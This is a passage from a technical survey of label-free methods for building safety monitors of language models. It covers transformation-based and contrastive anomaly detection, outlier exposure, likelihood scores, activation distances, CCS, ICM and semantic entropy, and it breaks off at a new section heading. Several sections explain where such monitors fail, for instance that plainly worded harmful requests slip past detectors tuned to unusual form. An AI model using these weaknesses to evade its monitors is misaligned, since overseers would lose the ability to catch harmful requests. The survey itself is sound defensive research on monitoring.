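An anomaly of form is visible on the surface of the input, such as a scratch on a photographed screw or a string of nonsense characters in a prompt. An anomaly of meaning looks ordinary on the surface but has out-of-place content, such as a cat among photographs of dogs or a plainly worded request for help with a poisoning.

A detector can be good at finding one kind of anomaly and poor at finding another. The survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reports that methods based on recognising transformations greatly improved the detection of semantic anomalies on CIFAR-10. The same methods did poorly on MVTecAD, a set of photographs of manufactured goods where the anomalies are mostly small defects.

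Jailbreaks often have an unusual form. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with labels to tell jailbreaks from genuine prompts. They concluded that "explicit reflexivity" in a prompt's structure, presumably wording that refers to the prompt or the model itself, could be a sign of a jailbreak. A harmful request in ordinary prose doesn't need such wording, which may be why the monitor of Min and colleagues caught most template jailbreaks on Llama-3 but few plain harmful requests.

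A safety monitor has to detect intent, which is only one part of a text's meaning. For example, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "Which cleaning products could I mix to make my neighbour ill?" have the same subject and most of the same words but differ in intent. The older text benchmarks test whether a detector can separate subjects, such as sports news from business news, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it can detect intent.

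### Recognising transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, applied 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations to every normal image. They trained a network to predict which combination had produced each result. To score a new image $x$, their program applies all $k = 72$ transformations $T_j$ and checks how much probability the network gives to the right answer each time. The simpler of their two scores is the average

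$$n(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[ y(T_j(x)) \big]_j$$

where $y$ is the network's list of probabilities and the subscript picks out the correct one. A low $n(x)$ marks an anomaly. Their main score also takes into account how the probabilities usually vary on normal images, and does slightly better.

The mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.860, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD, the best earlier method in the comparison. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, it was 0.888, and no competing method scored above 0.525.

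The method depends on transformations that the network can identify in normal data but misidentifies in anomalies. Golan and El-Yaniv showed this with handwritten digits and a single transformation, a mirror flip. With 3 as the normal digit and 8 as the anomaly, the AUROC was 0.957. An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so the network had little to learn when the roles were reversed, and the AUROC fell to 0.646. Replacing the flip with a sideways shift raised this AUROC to 0.919.

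Variety within the normal class also made anomalies harder to detect. On a collection with broader classes, the AUROC was 0.650 for insects and 0.591 for household electrical devices. Traffic to a chat assistant is far more varied than either class.

Rotations make no sense for a row of numbers, such as a record of a network connection. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, therefore used random matrices as transformations, $T_m(x) = W_m x + b_m$. Their method, GOAD, also changes how the network gives its answer. The network $f$ gathers all data that went through transformation $m$ around a centre $c_m$, and the probability of that transformation depends on the distances to all $M$ centres:

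$$P(m \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(T_m(x)) - c_m \rVert^2} + \epsilon}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\lVert f(T_m(x)) - c_{m'} \rVert^2} + M\epsilon}$$

The anomaly score is the sum of $-\ln P(m \mid x)$ over all transformations.

The small constant $\epsilon$ addresses a weakness of the earlier method, which is that a classifier trained only on normal data may be confident about inputs far from anything it has seen. Suppose there are two centres, at squared distances of 1 and 5 from a familiar point. Without $\epsilon$, the nearer centre gets a probability of 0.98. A strange point at squared distances of 100 and 104 gets the same 0.98, because the probability depends only on the difference between the squared distances. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the familiar point stays at 0.98 and the strange one drops to 0.5, which raises its anomaly score.

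GOAD reached an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 98.9% on records of simulated network attacks, compared with 95.9% for the best alternative. However, Bergman and Hoshen set the threshold so that the number of alarms matched the true number of attacks, which an operator would not know. On CIFAR-10, GOAD with the usual geometric transformations reached 0.882. Random matrices were not competitive on these images because they scramble neighbouring pixels.

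Later work kept GOAD's task of predicting which transformation was applied but simplified parts of the method. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) reports similar results with an ordinary classifier in place of the distances. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) lists several successors to GOAD, including one for tables that contrasts different parts of a record.

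There is no obvious equivalent of the mirror flip for detecting harmful intent. The transformation would have to be easy to recognise in safe requests and hard to recognise in harmful ones. Both questions about cleaning products are ordinary English, so a network that can tell when the words of one have been shuffled, or every third word deleted, can do the same for the other. The approach might still catch nonsense text, which is unusual in form.

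GOAD's random matrices could be applied directly to activations, which avoids the need to transform text. The network would still learn only what typical activations look like, so it would probably share the weaknesses of the other one-class detectors.

### Contrastive learning with shifted copies

Contrastive learning trains a network to match different versions of the same item. A program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing the colours, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers $z$. The loss for one copy is

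$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z, z_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z, z')/\tau}}$$

where $z_+$ belongs to the other copy of the same image and the sum runs over every other copy in the batch, including $z_+$. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. The loss falls when the matching copies move together and the rest move away.

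Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and had the network push these away from the original. A rotated dog then serves as an example of something close to normal that the network should still keep apart. The basic score for a new image is

$$s(x) = \max_m \, \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

which is its similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$, multiplied by the length of $z(x)$. Training tends to lengthen $z$ for familiar images, so a low score marks an anomaly. The full method also predicts the rotation and combines the scores.

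CSI trains a network to push rotated copies of an image away from the original. It raised the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901, the previous best, to 0.943. The AUROC was 0.879 without rotated copies and 0.765 when training pulled them towards the original. On photographs of textures, which look much the same at any angle, pushing rotated copies away made detection worse, while adding noise to the copies helped.

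Tack and colleagues also found that faulty resizing had left artefacts in two popular test datasets, which made their images easy to detect. On a repaired version of one of them, LSUN, CSI's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903, and a rotation-prediction detector's fell from 0.892 to 0.777. Some of the apparent success at recognising unfamiliar scenes therefore came from detecting resizing artefacts, which are an anomaly of form.

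For text, two paraphrases of a request could serve as the matching copies. A suitable shift is harder to find. Changing "prevent" to "cause" in "How can I prevent a gas leak?" turns a safe request into a harmful one, which is what the method needs. But choosing such edits requires deciding what counts as harm, and the edited texts are labeled harmful examples, much like the synthetic texts used to train Constitutional Classifiers. Edits chosen without regard to harm, such as reordering sentences, would mostly teach the network about form.

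### Two detectors built for text

Manolache, Brad and Burceanu (2021), in *DATE*, adapted the transformation puzzle to text. Their program hides some of the words according to one of 50 fixed patterns and fills the gaps with other words. "Bank hikes prices before election" might become "bank hikes fees before referendum". The network has to say which words are replacements and which pattern the program used. To score a new text of $T$ words, the program leaves it unaltered and averages the probability that each word $x_i$ is original:

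$$\mathrm{PL}(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} P(x_i \text{ is original} \mid x)$$

The network is less certain about unfamiliar text, so a low average marks an anomaly.

On AG News, which has four subjects, DATE reached a mean AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.831 for an earlier detector called CVDD. Training DATE only to identify the replaced words gave 0.894, so training it to identify the pattern of replacements as well added little accuracy, though it made training more stable. The gain on a second collection, 20 Newsgroups, is less clear. Manolache and colleagues report 13.5 points, while *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024), a later thesis on the method, reports 4.7.

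In one example from the thesis, a detector trained on sports news marks the political words in a report from Hong Kong as anomalous. The thesis also describes training the detector on one author's texts and using it to identify texts by other writers. The anomaly score evidently responds to subject and style, neither of which shows whether a request is harmful.

Manolache and colleagues trained their network from scratch because, they argued, pretraining on other text would expose it to the anomalies, which it would then treat as normal. This is a serious problem for a modern language model, whose training data includes text about crime and poisons. It could probably detect a replaced word in a fluent harmful request as easily as in a safe one. A small network trained only on safe traffic would avoid this problem, but it would capture meaning much less well than the pretrained model.

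CVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues published in 2019, starts from pretrained word representations. An attention mechanism weights the words in a text, and the method compares the result with several "context vectors" that serve as topic centres. Training adjusts the attention mechanism and the context vectors so that normal texts end up close to the centres. In the comparison by Manolache and colleagues, this added complexity didn't help on 20 Newsgroups, where CVDD averaged about 0.70 and an ordinary one-class support vector machine about 0.72.

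Chen and colleagues tested CVDD on activations from current language models. Its AUROC averaged 0.692 on the five models with at least eight billion parameters, while the plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.893. CVDD reached 0.806 with sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. Each input was a single activation from the end of the model's response, so the attention mechanism probably had little effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using topic centres on raw activations than against the original method.

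### Unrelated data as stand-in anomalies

Outlier exposure gives a detector something to contrast with the normal data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, started from a classifier that sorts normal texts into known classes, such as newsgroups, and used its highest class probability as a measure of normality. They then trained it further on unrelated text, with the loss

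$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{normal}} \big[ -\ln f_y(x) \big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{stand-in}} \big[ H(\mathcal{U}; f(x')) \big]$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes for a stand-in $x'$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of this term. With four classes, the classifier should give a normal text probabilities such as 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and give a stand-in 0.25 for each class.

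Using Wikipedia sentences as stand-ins for anomalies raised the average AUROC from 0.827 to 0.977 for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 0.616 to 0.893 for a classifier of film reviews. At a threshold that caught 90% of anomalies, the false-alarm rate on film reviews fell from 74.9% to 27.3%. The classifiers needed labels for the normal classes but not for the anomalies used in the tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the stand-ins did not have to resemble the eventual anomalies. A classifier of house numbers learned to flag emojis when its stand-ins were photographs of natural scenes. Diversity mattered more, and a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 hardly improved when its stand-ins came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Artificial images helped only slightly. When the stand-ins were images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised their pattern.

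Processing the stand-in anomalies to look more like the normal texts significantly improved detection on text, since the network could otherwise rely on superficial cues. But stand-ins do not always help. Tack and colleagues found that simply adding unrelated images to CSI made it worse.

Unrelated text may not help a safety monitor. In these tests, anything from outside the normal collection counted as an anomaly, so learning to recognise foreign text was enough. But a user of a chat assistant may paste in a Wikipedia article for good reasons, and a monitor that had learned to flag encyclopedic prose would raise false alarms. Texts that stand in for harmful requests would probably have to differ from safe requests in the same way that harmful ones do. Someone would then have to choose or write them because they are harmful, which amounts to labelling them.

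The finding about closeness does seem to carry over, since permitted texts on neighbouring subjects also helped Constitutional Classifiers.

### When anomalies look more likely than normal data

A generative model assigns a probability, or likelihood, to every input. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that flagging low-likelihood inputs as anomalies can fail badly with images. Hendrycks and colleagues observed the same failure in PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts a text token by token. They trained it on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and tested whether its likelihoods could distinguish new photographs of the same kind from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.158, which means the model usually gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs.

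A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet a real series almost never looks like that. Simple images likewise get high likelihoods because they are easy to predict. Later methods correct for this. In the comparison Tack and colleagues give, adjusting for an image's complexity raised the AUROC of Glow, another generative model, from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, the adjusted score's AUROC was still only 0.736.

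A language model already computes the likelihood of a text, so a monitor can use low likelihood as a sign of an anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained on newspaper text. The average improbability per word separated other kinds of text from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.812, which outlier exposure raised to 0.992. But likelihood mostly measures a text's form, not whether it is harmful. A nonsense suffix on a jailbreak is improbable, but so is a rare surname or a line of unusual code. A well-written request for help with a crime may be quite predictable, and one word repeated a hundred times soon becomes even more predictable.

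### Choosing the puzzle with labels

All the puzzle-based methods need someone to choose the puzzle. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes the choice of augmentation, the way a program alters the data, as decisive for success, and notes that no labelled anomalies are available during training to guide it. In 2022, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu argued that many published results had used labels to make this choice, which is a form of hidden supervision.

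Golan and El-Yaniv tried blurring and sharpening at an early stage and dropped both because they "degraded performance", presumably judged by how well the detector found known anomalies. Manolache and colleagues compared three scoring rules for DATE on AG News and got AUROCs of 0.724, 0.731 and 0.900. An operator without labels could not have run that comparison.

Tack and colleagues partly solve this problem with a rule for choosing the shift without any anomalies. They train an ordinary contrastive network and pick the transformation whose outputs the network most easily distinguishes from the original images. The rule correctly favoured rotation for CIFAR-10 and noise for textures, though they needed labelled tests to confirm these choices.

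### Pretrained features with a simple distance

The best-supported approach for language models applies a simple distance measure to the features the model learned in its general training, like the one-class detectors of the previous section, without training a puzzle-solving network. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes an especially simple version. It finds the single direction in which the activations of safe prompts vary most, then scores a new prompt by how far the direction of its last-token activation deviates from this one.

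Pretraining is less of a problem for distance-based detection than it would be for DATE. DATE's score is based on prediction, so it becomes less reliable if the model has already seen similar harmful text. A distance score depends instead on whether the trusted set contains similar text, and pretraining can improve it because the model learns to place texts with different meanings further apart.

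The results of Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. On the five larger models, a Gaussian mixture fitted to activations averaged an AUROC of 0.903, close to the 0.909 of their own best method. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, every label-free method scored below 0.80, and they attribute this to poorer representations.

However, these scores depend heavily on which safe cases the test includes. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that their trusted set did not cover: everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. They then ran their simpler detector, which measures distance from the nearest cluster of safe examples. Its AUROCs in the main test are shown for comparison.

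| Model | Main test | With new harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.386 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.454 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.265 |

On three of the six models, a harmful case was more likely to score below a random safe case than above it. The detector measured novelty, and the new harmless text was often more novel than the harmful text. On Llama 3 8B, the harmful cases and the new harmless ones formed different clusters, so the features contain information that separates them, but distance from the trusted set cannot show which group is dangerous.

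### How each idea transfers

| Idea | Assumption | Does it hold for language models? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting transformations | The network recognises changes in normal data and misjudges them in anomalies | Probably not for harmful intent; perhaps for nonsense text | Tests on images and tables; Golan and El-Yaniv show the dependence on the transformation with mirrored digits |
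| Contrastive learning with shifted copies | A simple change to normal data produces a useful near-anomaly | Only if the change introduces harm, which makes it a form of label | Tests on images; Tack and colleagues found that rotation fails on textures |
| Replaced words (DATE) | The network is less certain about unfamiliar text | Doubtful after broad pretraining | Manolache and colleagues: 0.900 on news subjects, with no test of intent |
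| Topic centres with attention (CVDD) | Normal texts gather around a few topics | Weakly, since safe traffic has a great many | Chen and colleagues: 0.692 on activations, 0.806 on sparse autoencoder features |
| Outlier exposure | Learning to reject the stand-ins also teaches the network to reject real anomalies | Probably only if the stand-ins differ from safe text as harmful text does | Hendrycks and colleagues: large gains at detecting foreign text, with no test of intent |
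| Likelihood | Anomalies are improbable | For some anomalies of form; not for fluent harmful requests | Hendrycks and colleagues: 0.158 on house numbers |
| Pretrained features with a simple distance | Harmful cases lie further from the trusted set than safe ones | Often on larger models, if the trusted set covers the safe traffic | Chen and colleagues: 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance; 0.265 to 0.750 for a cluster-based distance with new harmless text |

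## How can a model's agreement with itself replace labels?

Methods based on self-agreement ask a model a question, such as whether a claim is true, and rely on a rule that correct answers satisfy. For example, "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right, and a model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time it is asked. A program can check such rules without having any of the correct answers. These methods also don't need a trusted set, unlike methods that measure distance from one, which cannot show whether an unusual case is dangerous.

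Nearly all of this research is about truth. Developers could build a monitor by applying the same methods to a question about harm, or by treating false answers as the harm to detect.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

A language model may repeat a common misconception because it learned to imitate human text, even if its activations distinguish the true answer from the false one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for that distinction with a method they call Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS):

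1. A program turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is $x^+$ and "Are cats mammals? No" is $x^-$.
2. The language model processes both texts, and the program saves the activations of the last token.
3. The program subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".
4. It trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p(x^+)$ or $p(x^-)$.

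Step 3 needs the subtraction because the texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose each activation had two numbers, the first for the last word and the second for truth. The "Yes" text about cats might lie at (5, 1) and the "No" text at (−5, −1). For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", where "No" is correct, the "Yes" text would lie at (5, −1) and the "No" text at (−5, 1). The "Yes" mean is then (5, 0) and the "No" mean is (−5, 0). Subtracting each mean from its own group of texts makes the first number zero in all four activations and leaves the truth number unchanged.

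The probe's training loss for one pair is

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would meet this condition, so the second term penalises low confidence. The second term alone would be minimised by a probability of zero for both answers, which the first term penalises.

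| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all much older than today's chat assistants, and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, leaving out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

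For a monitor, it matters more whether the probe still works when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of the CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in front of the question affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. The probe was also robust only when it read activations from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

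### Using the direction of greatest variance

Burns and colleagues found that a simpler calculation works almost as well. After subtracting the means, the program takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. In the example above, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so they vary only along the truth direction. The program then sorts the questions into two groups by whether their differences fall above or below zero along this direction.

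This method averaged 70.1%. A version that looks for a direction separating the differences into two tight groups averaged 70.2%. Both assume that truth is the main thing that varies between the pairs once the last word is accounted for.

This assumption is harder to defend for harm, because harmful cases are rare. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct about half the time. If only one case in a thousand is harmful, the variance along a harm direction is about 250 times smaller than in a balanced set, and some unrelated property could easily vary more. CCS has a similar problem, because the mean it subtracts is almost the same as a typical safe case. Nearly every pair ends up close to zero, where the probe can hardly tell the pair's two texts apart. An operator cannot balance the traffic without first knowing which cases are harmful.

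### Which end means "true"

If a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the reversed probe gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 either way. CCS can therefore separate true from false answers without identifying which group is true. The principal component has the same problem, because reversing a direction doesn't change the variance along it.

For each test set, Burns and colleagues scored the predictions twice, treating each group in turn as the true one, and reported the higher accuracy. This is a form of hidden supervision, and it means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. They also describe a way to find out which group is true without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that the joined statement lands in is therefore the false one.

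A similar rule might work for harm, because a message that contains both a harmful request and a safe one is harmful as a whole. The rule would work only if the model represents such combinations correctly, and Burns and colleagues present their version only as possible in principle. Using a few labelled examples would be easier.

### Contrast pairs about harm

An operator could turn CCS into a monitor of harm by following each user request with "Is this request harmful? Yes" and "Is this request harmful? No", and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Burns and colleagues point out that the model must be able to judge the question and must do so while it processes the text. Even then, the probe may find something else. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and others proved in 2023 that other features can satisfy the same loss. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised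 Elicitation* (2026) reports stress tests in which salient features other than truth misled every method studied.

None of the ten datasets concerned harmful requests, and Burns and colleagues did not test the method on models that lie or deceive. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest test, which used CCS to pick the more helpful and harmless of two assistant answers. Accuracy was 53.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though the researchers used labels to choose the best layer and the better end of the direction. This early result is discouraging, but the task mixes helpfulness with harm, so a test of harm alone might give a different result.

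### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues developed a different method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which produces labels for a whole dataset. It searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

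Each term in the sum is the log probability that the model assigns to label $y_i$ given all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and the weight $\alpha$ was between 20 and 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. The set also includes the reverse of each claim. Given that the first claim is labelled true, a model will probably predict that the second is true as well, so labelling both claims true and their reverses false gives a high score. With invented numbers, if the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities sum to −0.42. If the labels instead mark honesty and cheating as the more harmless options, the probabilities might drop to 0.3 and the sum to −4.8.

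The contradiction count prevents the trivial solution of labeling every claim "true". Those labels would be very easy to predict, but they would contradict each other whenever the set includes both a claim and its reverse.

Reversing every label in the example would also avoid contradictions. But the prompt contains the word "harmless", and the model has learned what this word usually means, so it should assign the correct labels a higher probability. ICM can therefore use the wording of the question to identify which of the two sets of labels is correct, which the CCS loss cannot do.

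There are far too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so the program builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled. Examples with a logical connection to the labelled ones get priority.
3. The model predicts a label for this example from the other labelled ones.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
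5. The program accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it accepts the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ shrinks during the search.

With $T$ at its starting value of 10, the program accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time, but this rate drops below 1% by the time $T$ has fallen to 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

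### Accuracy without labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters on labels from several sources. In the GSM8K task, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In the Alpaca task, it judges which of two assistant answers is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it identifies which of two blog posts a man wrote. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

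| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

ICM did nearly as well as correct labels on three tasks, and better than labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model, on all four. On Alpaca, the reference labels came from one person per example, while the test used the majority vote of four people. ICM's lead there may be due more to noise in the human labels than to the method, and 68% is a modest result on the task closest to safety.

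People are bad at the gender task. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test examples, while ICM brought out an ability the model already had. This is some evidence that a label-free method can help with tasks people cannot judge, at least when the model already understands a simple description of the task.

Wen and colleagues were suspicious because their results were so close to those from training on real labels. They removed the labels from the data file and ran the method again, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with a different model and different code. They could not check whether Llama's training data included the benchmarks. However, the models scored only 48% to 60% on the first three tasks before any further training.

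The researchers also compared ICM's labels with a set of labels that had the same number of errors, placed at random. ICM's labels worked much better, probably because their errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. If the model misunderstands some type of harm, ICM's labels will repeat that misunderstanding consistently, and a monitor trained on them would likely make the same kind of error.

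### An assistant trained without human preferences

Developers often train chat assistants with a reward model, a program that scores answers and usually learns from human preferences. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, and relabels the part left out.

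On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, which was presumably trained on human labels.

Tests of the reward models alone were less favourable. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels gave better average accuracy than ICM on the same number of pairs, though ICM on 5,000 pairs was 6% better than 512 human labels. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly better even than all 5,000 human labels. In an earlier version of the work, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues summarise in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an assistant based on Haiku also outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

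### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues tested the limits of ICM with a task they expected it to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. The prompt gave no hint of this preference. ICM did no better than chance with Llama 70B, because the model had not learned to associate mentions of the sun with better poems.

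*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this failure. It defines coherence as the log probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, predicting each one from those before it. The more coherent a set is, the fewer bits it takes to describe given what the model has already learned. A set with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The paper proves that preferring short descriptions is most useful when the model's probabilities closely match the process that produced the correct answers. The preference for the sun did not come from anything the model had learned, so it did not shorten the description.

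Their theorem applies to training with some labels, and they only conjecture about when the preference is enough without any. ICM also maximises a slightly different quantity, because it predicts each label from all the others.

A safety policy can contain rules that are as arbitrary to the model as the preference for the sun. For example, the policy behind Constitutional Classifiers may draw the line between permitted and forbidden chemistry in a different place than a model's general idea of harm would. Wen and colleagues suggest putting a written principle in the prompt and using ICM to label which answer follows it better. The policy would then be a source of supervision, and people would still have to check that the model interprets it as intended.

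To build a monitor this way, an operator would run ICM on unlabelled exchanges with a claim such as "This exchange is harmful", then train a classifier on the resulting labels. Rare harms are a problem here too. If nearly all traffic is safe, labelling everything safe is highly predictable and nearly correct. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction rule on Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. That rule works well for comparisons, where exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" is true, but it is much weaker for single exchanges. An operator could instead use comparisons of the form "A is more harmful than B", but these would rank exchanges without showing where to set the alarm threshold.

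Wen and colleagues did not test such a monitor. Their safety results compare answer quality and do not measure a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to three moral-judgement benchmarks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. This is closer to the subject of harm, but judging whether an action is wrong is still a different task from finding a few dangerous requests in ordinary traffic.

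### Agreement across repeated answers

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this variation to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

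Their program samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Another language model decides whether one answer implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

In the simpler version of the method, $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The entropy $H$ is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.61 if seven name one protein variant and three name another, and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. The method treats an answer as unreliable when $H$ is high.

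Grouping by meaning requires judgement about which differences matter. In one test, some answers gave the exact date a television service began and others gave only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy, which needs no labels, predicts wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. A classifier trained with labels on the model's activations reached 0.687, though it had only 400 training examples from each dataset. In later experiments, probes trained with labels usually did better than semantic entropy.

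For longer texts, the program breaks the text into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and checks whether the model answers them consistently. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Probes that predict the disagreement

Sampling ten answers multiplies the compute each question needs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a way to estimate the entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed the need for repeated sampling once the monitor is in use. For each training question, they save the model's activations from a single answer, then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. A program splits the questions into high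 and low entropy, and a linear probe learns to predict a question's group from the activations. The training target comes entirely from the model's own answers.

The probes predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, before the model had generated an answer. In another test, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and both its semantic entropy and the probe's scores fell, although the probe had never been trained on such passages. One of the best results, on a biomedical dataset, is less interesting because many of the questions had yes-or-no answers. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising such questions.

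Kossen and colleagues also compared how well these probes and probes trained on correctness labels detect wrong answers. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar tasks, where their AUROC differed on average by no more than 0.03 in either direction. On tasks absent from the training data, the label-free probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to find in its activations than whether its answer is correct, which depends on outside facts, and that labelled probes may learn features of one dataset that do not carry over to others. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

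In a later, less encouraging test, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the label-free methods, including semantic entropy, performed close to chance on long answers from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. On short answers, the best label-free measure on average was the probability the model gave to its answer, which requires no repeated sampling.

### Errors the model repeats

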